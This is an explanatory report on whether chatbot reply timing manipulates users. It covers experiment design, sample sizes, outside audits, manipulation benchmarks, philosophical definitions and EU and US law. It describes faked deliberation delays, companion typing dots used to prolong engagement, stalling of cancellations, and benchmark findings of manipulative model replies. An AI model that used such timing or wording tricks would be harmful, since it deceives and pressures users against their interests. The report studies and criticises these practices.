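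**Randomizing at each turn** means that software chooses at random how to deliver each reply, after the model has written it. At any given turn, the fast and slow replies then follow the same kinds of conversation on average. If people are more likely to leave after a slow reply, the delay is the reason.

This is an efficient design, but it measures the effect of one slow reply among faster ones, and the contrast between waits may affect people's judgments. To see how much contrast matters, a researcher could give some people the same speed throughout. The design also can't show what constant slowness does over months, and a purchase at the end of the conversation would reflect a mixture of speeds. The analysis also has to treat ten replies to one person differently from one reply to each of ten people.

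Measuring **first-turn outcomes**, before the user writes again, avoids the problem. The user writes the opening message before any reply arrives, so delivery can't have influenced it. The reply can still answer the user's own question, provided that the model finishes writing it before software randomly selects how to deliver it. However, a single exchange leaves no time for trust or attachment to build.

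First-turn outcomes give the most secure evidence about the effect of delivery with the words held fixed, and they are easy to include in a longer study. A researcher could assign each person one speed for the whole conversation, keep the model unaware of it, and record a decision after the first reply and another at the end. If the groups differ only at the end, the speed may have changed what was said, which the researcher could check in the transcripts.

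### How many people an experiment needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For a two-sided test these standards correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve, which add up to 2.80. To compare two average ratings,

people per group = 2 × 2.80² ÷ (gap in standard deviations)²

In Tan's study, thoughtfulness ratings averaged 5.76 after a 2-second delay and 6.09 after a 9-second delay. The standard deviations were 1.18 and 0.90, or about 1.05 combined. The gap of 0.33 points is therefore about 0.31 standard deviations, for which the formula gives a sample size of about 160 people per group.

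To compare two rates of compliance, p and q,

people per group = 2.80² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

If a delay raised compliance from 40% to 45%, detecting the effect would take 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,530 people per group. That is 3,060 people in total, compared with 320 for the ratings. The larger sample needed to measure compliance probably helps explain why so many studies of delivery stop at ratings.

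Tan's experiment had about 80 people per group and was planned around an effect larger than 0.31 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two groups that size would detect a gap of 0.31 only about half the time. Gaps that reach significance in experiments of this size tend to be overestimates, because smaller ones go undetected. If the true gap were half as large, a new study would need about 640 people per group to detect it reliably.

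Showing each person both delays would require far fewer participants. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two ratings, about 80 people in total would be enough. But people who experience both delays can compare them, so the result might not apply to users who experience only one.

Interactions require larger samples. Detecting the 8-point interaction in the savings example would take about 940 people in each of the four groups, or 3,760 in all. Testing only the persuasive text would take about 550 people per group to detect its 8-point rise, but wouldn't show whether the effect depended on the text.

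A large company can easily reach these numbers. If a product had a million users a day and each received the request once, 3,060 of them would receive it in under five minutes. Operators can therefore measure small effects of timing that outside researchers would struggle to detect.

### Auditing a product from outside

An outside auditor who can't run experiments on a company's users can still measure how the product delivers replies. The auditor opens test accounts, sends prepared messages and records when each piece of a reply reaches the device and when it appears on the screen. In a web browser, the developer tools show when data arrives, and a short script can record changes to the page. In a phone app, the auditor may have to film the screen and compare the video with the times of the network traffic.

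Suppose that one message produced this log (the figures are invented):

| Event | Seconds after sending |
|---|---|
| First text reaches the device | 1.8 |
| Last text reaches the device | 2.9 |
| Typing dots disappear and the full reply appears | 6.8 |

The app showed typing dots for 3.9 seconds after it had received the complete reply, so neither the model nor the network could have caused that part of the wait. The delay grew steadily with the length of the reply, which makes an innocent cause, such as a safety check on the device or a slow phone, possible but unlikely.

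When the text itself arrives late, the auditor has to work out whether computation explains the delay, and varying the length of the reply helps. A model that generates 25 tokens a second writes around 100 characters a second, so a server that waited for a complete 200-character reply would add about 2 seconds. Typing the same reply at 0.3 seconds per character, the rate in the Turing test, would take 60 seconds. The spread of the delays also helps, because queues produce many short waits and a few very long ones, whereas a simple timer produces waits of nearly equal length.

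To find out whether a product slows down for emotional messages, the auditor can send matched pairs such as these:

- "My dog died this morning and I can't face going to work."
- "My car died this morning and I can't get to work today."

Each message has 12 words. The auditor would send many such pairs in random order at the same times of day, so that congestion affected both kinds of message equally, and then compare waits for replies of similar length. If replies to the messages about grief consistently took three seconds longer, the difference would need explaining, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had designed a sympathetic pause. A message about a death might also pass through an extra safety filter, go to a different model, or trigger more hidden reasoning.

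The main limit of an outside audit is that, from a user's browser, text held back on the server, as in Tan's experiment, would look much like the output of a slow model. A perfectly even stream might raise suspicion, but ordinary smoothing also makes streams even. An outside auditor can't see the queue, the hidden reasoning or a timer on the server. The auditor also can't use test accounts to learn whether the company gives other users different delays, why it chose those delays, or how people respond to them.

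Settling such questions requires the company's records of when each request arrived, when the model produced its first text and when the server sent it, along with the settings of any timers. Chen and colleagues had similar records for compar:IA, whose code and server times are public, but they had no times from visitors' browsers. If they had relied on the code alone, they would have overestimated the pauses, because a fault made them shorter than the code specified.

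### What tests of manipulation record

Developers and researchers already test models for manipulation, but mostly by scoring text. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of those models check each reply for "dark patterns", designs that push users towards things they didn't intend. They found at least one of six kinds of dark pattern in 48% of cases on average. One of the six is "user retention", which they define as trying to foster a sense of friendship with the user. A judge can find this in a transcript when a model does it with words, but an app can also try to do it with typing dots or the timing of a message, which the transcript wouldn't show.

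Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't systematically test the private instructions inside finished products, and that nagging could appear in apps that send push notifications. Delivery is similarly hard to test because it is part of the product. A test that sends prompts directly to a model bypasses the interface that adds the typing indicator.

Newer tests use longer conversations but still judge what the model writes. *CogManip*, by Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. It scores 15 strategies, including false urgency, and the judge reads the model's stated reasoning as well as its replies. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), gathered 809 measures from 26 benchmarks and applied them to ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, and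 a judge model scored the transcripts. The companionship benchmark by Kaffee and colleagues also labels the text of replies.

Recording reply times in these tests would be useful, especially if researchers ran the same prompts through the finished app. This would show how the product behaves but not how its timing affects people, because a simulated user doesn't get bored, touched or suspicious during a nine-second wait. Voice benchmarks time the replies, but they use audio recordings in place of a listener who could be persuaded.

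Scoring transcripts is a poor substitute for observing people, even when studying the effect of words. In Akbulut's policy discussions, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a goal. Yet participants in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their views or acted on them. Some cues, such as appeals to fear, were associated with less change. A score for suspicious pauses could easily be just as weakly related to what users do.

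A delivery study should record what users decide rather than rely on asking whether they noticed anything. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative turn. Brief warnings during the chat lowered compliance with the AI's steering from 71.7% to 53.7%, but they didn't make people significantly more aware of the manipulation. People can evidently resist influence, and presumably also give in to it, without reporting it.

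### What a study should report

Many disagreements about delivery are hard to resolve because the studies describe it too briefly for anyone to compare or repeat. Five items would cover most of what a reader needs:

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay distribution | Response delays measured on the user's device, for each group | Median 9.1 s, with 90% between 8.9 and 9.8 s |
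| Display rule | What the screen shows during the wait, and how the text then appears | Pulsing dots, then streaming at 25 tokens a second |
| Splitting rule | When one reply becomes several messages, and the gaps between them | Replies over 200 characters split between sentences, 2 s apart |
| Behavioral outcome | An action, with everyone assigned to the group in the total | 152 of 400 people started an application within a day |
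| User groups | Results by experience with chatbots, and whether people knew they were talking to one | New and daily users, all told it was an AI |

Studies should use the delays people actually experienced, since these can differ a good deal from the intended ones, as they did on compar:IA. A study without a behavioral outcome should describe its result as a rating and draw no conclusions about compliance.

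Reporting results separately for different groups of users matters because opposite effects can cancel out in the average. In the 2022 laboratory study by Gnewuch and colleagues, a short delay raised novices' ratings of social presence but lowered experienced users' ratings. With equal numbers of novices and experienced users, the average effect would have been a rise of 0.09 points, which looks like no effect.

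## When a timing choice is manipulation

An experiment can show that a nine-second wait makes more people follow a chatbot's career advice, but whether the operator has manipulated them depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. A delay does neither, but neither does wearing a suit to a job interview, which few people would call manipulation. A delay therefore needs some further fault to count as manipulation.

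### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three rough groups. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. In one influential version, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A delay set by a server timer fits this definition well, since a user who notices the wait still can't see its cause. But people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though both are hard to miss. Widening the definition to cover every influence other than giving reasons would also make it manipulative to wear a suit to a job interview.

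Timing also raises a separate problem for this account, because someone who thinks "it took longer, so it must have thought harder" is reasoning fairly well from a false premise. Massimo Renzo's account handles this better. He argues that manipulators lead people astray by exploiting their ability to respond to reasons, not by bypassing it.

That is close to the trickery account, on which a manipulator leads people into a false belief or another faulty state of mind, such as an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. An added wait can create the false belief that a model worked harder than it did, and typing dots can make a user feel misplaced guilt about leaving while a companion is "writing". *Interpersonal Manipulation* criticizes the trickery account but credits it with explaining many standard examples and avoiding the counterexamples that refute the hidden-influence account. The trickery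 account doesn't explain how nagging and peer pressure can be manipulative without tricking anyone.

On the pressure account, a manipulator makes it harder to refuse, though not so hard as to amount to coercion. Making people wait can do this. Suppose a chatbot replies instantly to customers who ask about an upgrade but takes 30 seconds over each message from customers who want to cancel. Some will give up, even though the chatbot has told them nothing false. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of deliberate obstacle "sludge".

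Each account misses something, so some philosophers combine the trickery and pressure accounts, while others doubt that any definition will work. Anne Barnhill suggests that it is often more useful in practice to identify what people object to in an influence and ask whether it really is a problem. To judge an AI system's timing, it helps to ask whether it implies something false, whether it serves the user's own aims, whether it would still have its effect if users were told about it, and who is most vulnerable to it.

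### Five cases

| Timing choice | Implies something false? | Serves the user's aims? | Would disclosure remove the effect? | Who is most vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text streamed as the model generates it | No | Yes, reading starts sooner | No, the benefit doesn't depend on ignorance | People who take a network stall for hesitation |
| Stored answer replayed slowly to look fresh | Yes, that the model is writing it now | Perhaps, if the pace makes reading easier | Unknown | People who need current information |
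| Wait added to make advice seem considered | Yes, that more work went into it | Only if they use the time to think | Probably in part, but untested | Novices and people who can't check the advice |
| Typing dots from a companion whose reply is ready | Yes, that the reply is still on its way | Rarely | Perhaps only in part | Lonely or strongly attached users |
| Announced pause before an irreversible purchase | No | Usually | No, it works openly | People who need to buy quickly |

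Streaming is the easiest case to judge because users correctly take the unfolding text to mean that the model is still writing. It still influences people. The same text won more votes on compar:IA when it was streamed, and voters may well not have realized that streaming affected their choice. But if hidden influence were enough to make something manipulation, nearly every chatbot would manipulate its users by default, which is a good reason to think it isn't enough.

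*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests minimizing word-by-word output and typing indicators in some products, because they contribute to an illusion of humanlike behavior. This makes sense for simulated typing, but less so for ordinary streaming, which shows text as the model generates it.

Replaying a stored answer as though it were fresh is harder to judge. There is a decent case for it on a site that compares models, such as compar:IA, because displaying both answers alike removes an unfair disadvantage. That reason doesn't apply to a shop's chatbot. A customer who watches a sentence about stock or prices appear gradually may assume that the chatbot has just checked, when the answer dates from last week. A label such as "saved answer from March 3" would correct this and still let the text appear at a comfortable pace.

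The added wait is the clearest case of trickery, at least when the operator adds it to make the advice seem carefully considered. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow down responses. But they also warn about "performative deliberation", a term they take from research on manipulative chatbot designs, in which slow pacing simulates mental effort and leads users to credit the system with too much reasoning.

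One defense of the added wait is that it benefits the user. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) define benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers were so keen to eradicate malicious deception that they ignored the useful kind. Their framework, borrowed from criminology, examines motive, means and opportunity. Applying it to chatbots, Tan and colleagues suggest that the motive might be to encourage reflection, the means is the visible delay, and the opportunity exists because users can't check how long the computing took. They add that the ethics depend partly on whether a truthful alternative is available.

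A chatbot that pauses to give people time to reflect can usually do so openly. It can say "take a moment to think about what you'd want from a new job" and then wait nine seconds. If the benefit disappears once people know the pause is timed, it probably came from a false belief about the pause and not from the time to think.

A timer delays bad answers as well as good ones, and makes both seem more thoughtful. This is a problem for the defense that people unfairly dismiss quick answers as shallow, so a delay makes their opinion of a good answer more accurate. An intended benefit also doesn't settle whether the delay is acceptable. Most philosophers who discuss manipulation for someone's own good think there is still some moral reason against it, even when other reasons outweigh it.

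The companion's typing dots prolong the wait and suggest that someone is composing a message. They can't be reassuring the user about a slow model, because the reply is already on the user's phone or the company's server. Some users want this effect. A person who role-plays with a fictional detective may enjoy having the detective take time to type, much as theatergoers enjoy having their emotions played on. An optional "realistic typing" setting would serve these users without misleading people who never asked for it.

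The pause before a purchase is the only one of the five that deliberately obstructs the user, yet it is among the easiest to defend. A message such as "your order goes through in 30 seconds, and you can cancel until then" is true and gives people a chance to catch a mistake. But those 30 seconds could cost someone the last seat on a flight to a funeral, so a way to skip the pause would be useful. Placement can also turn the pause into pressure, as when a shop makes customers wait before canceling a subscription but never before starting one.

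### Whether slowing people down helps them

A pause that gives people time to think is an example of positive friction. There is good evidence that some friction helps, but much less that waiting alone does. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe research in which security warnings that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. This supports the purchase pause, though those warnings also drew attention to the relevant information.

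Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six that made them work harder. One of the six answered only with questions. Another hid its answer and revealed it for 15 seconds at a time. All six made people feel that the writing was more their own than the ordinary chatbot did, but they also made the tasks longer and more demanding. Effects on memory were less consistent. People rated their own sense of ownership, and those ratings don't show that anyone wrote better or made fewer mistakes.

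Chen and Gero also considered a chatbot that withheld its answer for a long time, but dropped the idea because it "risked feeling punitive". They regard friction as productive only when it directs effort toward the task, the person's own reasoning or the answer. A silent nine-second delay doesn't reliably direct effort toward any of these. Only five of Tan's participants mentioned using the wait to plan or reread.

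Even friction designed to make users think can fail. "Cognitive forcing" means adding steps that interrupt automatic acceptance of an AI's output, for example by making users commit to a judgment first. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked AI-generated plans and drafts for errors. Those who used a version called "Assumptions" missed errors less often than those who used "WhatIf", but neither group differed reliably from people who had no such step.

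More friction isn't necessarily better, either. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a brief warning reduced compliance with the AI's steering. When the warning also required a written response, compliance was 63.0%, not reliably lower than the 71.7% among people who got no warning. Tan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a study that highlighted doubtful passages in AI text. People kept skimming when there were too few highlights, and reading became a burden when there were too many.

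An operator who defends an undisclosed delay as positive friction should therefore be able to show that users make better decisions with it. Higher ratings of the chatbot wouldn't be enough, since the delay could raise them just by deceiving users.

### Whether disclosure weakens the effect

In none of the experiments described here did researchers tell users that a timer adds the delay and then measure whether the delay still impressed them. Chen and colleagues propose a similar test for unfolding text, but nobody has run it. Zhang and colleagues explained a delay to users with a false claim about the chatbot's AI model, and the explanation made no detectable difference to users' trust.

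Experiments on sponsored product promotion suggest that knowing about an influence doesn't always cancel it. In one experiment cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of shoppers noticed the steering, and a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce it. In another they cite, people who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted product. A sentence about "response pacing" in the terms of service would probably have even less effect than a label beside the product.

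An effect that persists after disclosure can still be a concern. People who learn that a timer controls the typing dots, but still feel that a companion is thinking about them, may be unable to correct an impression they know to be false.

Tan and colleagues recommend giving users either insight into deliberate pacing or control over it. Control has the advantage that users can act on it, for example by pressing a "show now" button to skip a delay. The number who pressed it would be better evidence of what users want than a satisfaction rating.

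### Levels of humanlike deception

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose a way to grade cues that suggest a person. They argue that people attribute human qualities to machines automatically, so a designer who adds humanlike features and doesn't correct the resulting beliefs is deceiving people by omission. Designers often overlook this because they see such features as a pleasant extra. The framework has four levels, based on what a system claims about itself:

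| Level | What the system claims | When Babel and colleagues might allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | Machines such as robot vacuum cleaners |
| 1 | Humanlike features, with reminders that it is a machine | Most applications |
| 2 | Also some agency of its own, without correcting the user | With a strong reason, such as better learning or health |
| 3 | Also feelings, desires or a lasting self | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

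They would require informed consent at every level, given in a conversation about the system's aims, methods and risks, not in a user agreement. They leave room for the higher levels because they acknowledge doubts about whether a tutor or companion can be effective if it keeps reminding people that it is a machine.

Babel and colleagues don't grade typing dots, but their scale suggests where they would fall. Dots from a companion that regularly reminds users it is software would be at Level 1, while dots from one that lets users believe it has intentions would be at Level 2. If the app replaced the dots with "I've missed you so much", it would reach Level 3.

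The scale is less useful for judging whether timing is honest, because it measures how human a system is presented as being, not how much of what the system implies is true. A user who reads "I am just a robot" still doesn't know that the reply has been ready for ten seconds. A system could stay at Level 0 while using a fake progress bar that misrepresents all the work behind an answer. Babel and colleagues call the framework a preliminary draft and acknowledge that it assumes designers have good intentions, which isn't true at every company.

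### "Banal" deception

Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, examine deception so ordinary that people stop noticing it. They borrow the term "banal deception" from Simone Natale, who argues that deception can be part of how a technology normally works and that users take part in it. On this view, chatbots are easy to use because they resemble human conversation, and that ease makes people forget what they are dealing with. Narwane and colleagues list typing dots among the cues that keep users responding by reflex.

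They recognize that calling users complicit in their own deception may sound harsh, but their reason is hopeful, because people who help sustain an illusion may be able to withdraw from it. They propose more education, tools that help users intervene, added friction, and audits that follow conversations over time instead of examining screenshots.

This helps explain how someone can know that a companion is software and still wait for its typing dots as they would for a friend's. But the argument comes from a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the paper leaves open when ordinary assistance becomes deception. Users may also help create the illusion that someone is there without knowing, as the operator does, that the reply is already finished.

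### Whether manipulation policies should cover delivery

Companies and regulators who write rules against manipulation have to decide whether to cover timing. One reason to cover it is that users seldom notice it. Many of Tan's participants reported no delay, and people who do notice one can't tell whether a timer or a busy server caused it.

Reviewers who read transcripts can't see timing. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Siren Song of LLMs* that existing risk frameworks concentrate on harmful content and overlook subtler influences such as pacing, framing and emotional tone. They asked 34 people to compare manipulative and neutral chatbot replies. Participants readily spotted intrusions on privacy and false claims of authority but often accepted flattery and wordiness as normal chatbot behavior. The study didn't vary when the replies arrived, so it is only indirect evidence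 that people would overlook manipulative timing.

The best argument for counting timing choices as manipulation is that operators can tune timing by experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of an interface and keeps whichever one increases purchases or time on the platform. It could settle on an influence that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen it, even though nobody intended to mislead anyone. A rule that requires proof of intent would miss this case, but Michael Klenk's account of manipulation would cover it. He thinks people manipulate when they influence others without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. A product team that adopts the delay that produces the most sales, without asking why it works, would fit that description.

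Opponents can reply that every interface has some timing, so designers can't avoid influencing people. The encyclopedia answers a similar defense with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out the door just before it closes. This is a good answer to an operator who exploits timing, but it doesn't condemn every deliberate choice. A designer has to pick some pace for the text and can reasonably pick the one people find easiest to read.

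Opponents can also point out that the measured effects are often small or contradictory, and argue that a regulator with limited staff would do better to pursue the words companions use when people try to leave. That is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't show that the practice is acceptable. An average can hide a larger effect on novices, and an operator with millions of users can profit from even a very small effect. Advocates of inclusion shouldn't describe timing as a powerful means of control when the evidence doesn't support it.

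Most people probably take loading dots to mean only that an answer is coming, so a rule against them would achieve little. But that doesn't justify an app holding back a finished reply to seem more like a person.

The most practical objection to a ban on designed delays is that it would forbid pauses that help people along with fake deliberation. The supportive chatbot built by Jiang and colleagues, for example, paused after painful messages. A rule against false impressions would allow that pause and change only the label, "Assistant is reflecting quietly", which appeared while a timer ran. Replacing it with "Take all the time you need" would give the user the same silence without claiming that the software was reflecting.

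A workable rule could leave most timing alone and cover delays and cues that give a false impression of effort, care or humanity to influence what users do. Operators who tune timing by experiment may create such an impression without intending to, so the rule would have to apply to those who didn't check for it as well as those who intended it. It would also need a separate provision for pressure, because a chatbot can stall customers who want to cancel without deceiving them.

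## What laws and company rules say about timing

Most of the laws that could apply to a chatbot's timing target other problems, such as subliminal advertising, false product claims and teenage suicide. None of the main EU or American laws mentions timed delays or typing indicators. A case against an operator would therefore depend on general terms like "deceptive" and on how much harm the regulator has to show.

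### The AI Act's test, applied to an added delay

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. Under the guidelines, a system violates the ban only if it meets all of the listed conditions, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

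Suppose a career-advice chatbot has its reply ready after two seconds but holds it back for another seven so that the advice will seem carefully considered.

The ban covers AI systems, and a timer in the app is probably part of one, though it isn't an AI system by itself. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, describe a user interface as one of the components that turn a model into an AI system.

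The system must also use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted by Inside Privacy. A nine-second wait is hard to call subliminal because anyone can see it, even if some of Tan's participants didn't report one. The guidelines do list "temporal manipulation" as an example of a subliminal technique, where a system alters people's sense of time in ways that might make them impatient or dependent. But the career chatbot misleads people about how much work it did, not about how much time has passed, so "deceptive" fits better.

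The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying "even when there is no intention of manipulation", although the word "purposefully" might suggest that a regulator has to prove intent. This matters for a company whose software tried many delays and kept the one that sold the most, because the company may not have intended to manipulate anyone.

The technique must also aim to materially distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Higher ratings for thoughtfulness don't show such a distortion. The football study comes closer, because people based their bets on forecasts partly on response time, which was unrelated to accuracy.

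Another condition is that people take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. A randomized experiment can show this for a group. In the invented savings-account example, at least 8 in 100 readers of the persuasive text applied because of the humanized delivery, though nobody could tell which readers they were.

The last condition is that the practice causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely to cause" it, as the law firm Wiggin quotes the text. Most timing cases would not meet this condition. The recitals refer to important effects on health or finances, so quitting a steady job on bad advice might qualify. Spending 82 more seconds with an AI companion would not, unless the harm builds up over months. The recitals say harm can accumulate, but also that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws.

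A fraudulent version of Gressel and colleagues' texting agent would be a much easier case, because its victims could lose their savings. A regulator probably wouldn't need to work out how much the delays contributed, since the agent's other tactics are also deceptive. But fraud is already illegal, so the Act adds little. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, with the same harm requirement.

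### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are interacting with AI no later than the start of the interaction. The duty doesn't apply where the use of AI is obvious. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described chatbots and customer service assistants as facing "minimal obligations" under the Act, and adding one sentence at the top of a chat does take little effort.

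That sentence could help a lot against software that imitates a person texting, as the week-long texting study suggested. It helps much less against false signals of effort, because a user who knows the career adviser is a machine can still think it spent nine seconds working on the answer.

### Platform rules and addictive design

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, which could in principle cover typing dots. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that the article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. Such a platform stores users' content and distributes it to the public, which a private chat with a bot doesn't do. A companion app might count as a platform for the part of its service where users publish characters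 for others to chat with.

The Commission has started to use other parts of the DSA against the pace at which apps present content. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that in February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU*. These cases show that a regulator can object to how an app delivers content without objecting to the content itself, though neither case is about chatbots.

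### EU consumer law, now and as proposed

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 fits most timing choices better than the AI Act does. It covers misleading and aggressive practices by any trader who targets EU consumers, and it doesn't require significant harm. A misleading practice must be likely to affect a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that lawyers and officials now read this term to include the decision to keep using a service. On that reading, a companion that shows fake typing dots to keep someone in the chat could already break the law, even if the user pays nothing.

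On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal aims to replace 27 national versions of the rules with a single set and to add provisions on practices such as dark patterns and addictive design. Parliament and the Council of member states have yet to take positions on it. If adopted, the rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements.

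Three provisions matter most for timing:

- Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. It would apply to every trader with an online interface, which closes the gap that the DSA leaves for ordinary chatbots.
- A blacklist would ban ten deceptive designs in all circumstances. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, they include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.
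- Article 17 would make companies offer an off switch for features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including certain AI interactions.

Under Article 10, an operator could no longer defend the nine-second wait by arguing that nobody suffered significant harm. The regulator would still have to show that the wait was likely to deceive people or distort their economic behavior, and there is little evidence for either. The Commission could also add specific designs, such as fake typing indicators, to the blacklist without a new law, though the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects disputes over the limits of this power.

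The blacklist's ban on fake notifications might cover an app that announces a message from a companion when none exists. It is less clear whether it covers a real message saying that the companion has missed the user. The ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision might apply to a companion that keeps pleading after the user says goodbye, if saying goodbye counts as a decision.

Article 17 seems aimed partly at AI companions. Press reports on a leaked draft, summarized in Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), said it covered AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong interaction. Such an app might have to let users turn off check-ins or humanlike typing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the duty would extend to features whose effect on compulsive use a company could reasonably foresee, even if the company didn't intend that effect. Another article bans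 any conduct that undermines compliance, which should stop a company from hiding the off switch behind a slow-loading page.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that an off switch leaves the work to users. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt businesses. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies will use the off switch to defend features that are manipulative even with the switch. This is a fair concern about timing in particular, because someone who doesn't know that a delay is artificial has no reason to look for the setting.

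ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, makes the opposite objection. It argues that "addictive design" is a made-up category without clinical evidence behind it, and that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue instead that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and that they undermine users' autonomy. ITIF has a point about timing, since almost no experimental evidence shows that a schedule of messages by itself creates attachment. But its objection applies to Article 17 and not to Article 10, because a false typing indicator can deceive someone without addicting them.

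How the law should treat lonely users remains unsettled. The proposal would recognize that a "specific misfortune or circumstance" can make a consumer vulnerable, but only if it is grave enough to impair judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the move away from fixed categories like age and disability. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks this threshold is too high, because loneliness, exhaustion or distress can change how people respond to pressure. Someone who opens a companion app after a bad day may well not qualify as vulnerable.

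### The proposed rules for children

Article 14 of a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 17, 2026, would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers would have to avoid features and behaviors that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, except for the smallest companies, keep monitoring them afterwards.

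The phrase "features and behaviors" is broad enough to include typing dots, timed check-ins and pauses. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the proposal, together with the Digital Fairness Act, would put the term "addictive design" into the binding part of an EU legislative text for the first time.

But providers would have to predict dependency, and Roeingh doubts that anyone can say when attachment becomes dependency. A companion chatbot may remember a lonely child, say it missed them and invite them back without any single message being harmful. The proposal would also bar chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations by default, except for safety. That would prevent the kind of surprise recollection that made one adult user feel cared for, but it wouldn't stop a generic "come back soon", which requires no memory.

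### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

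A false explanation of a delay, like the one in Zhang's experiment, would be the simplest practice for a law or company rule to target, because in a commercial product it would be an ordinary misstatement.

A silent delay contains no statement, so the FTC would have to show what people infer from it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The 18% of Tan's participants who described the wait as thinking or processing might be such a minority. It would be harder to show that the inference mattered, because the delay had no detectable effect on trust and experiments that changed only the wait haven't measured what people buy.

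Unfairness is the better legal theory against a chatbot that stalls customers who want to cancel, because the delay wastes their time or makes them pay for another month, and they can't skip it. The FTC also has a stronger tool, a federal law that requires simple ways to cancel online subscriptions. The FTC relied partly on that law in its case over Amazon Prime, which Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in 2025.

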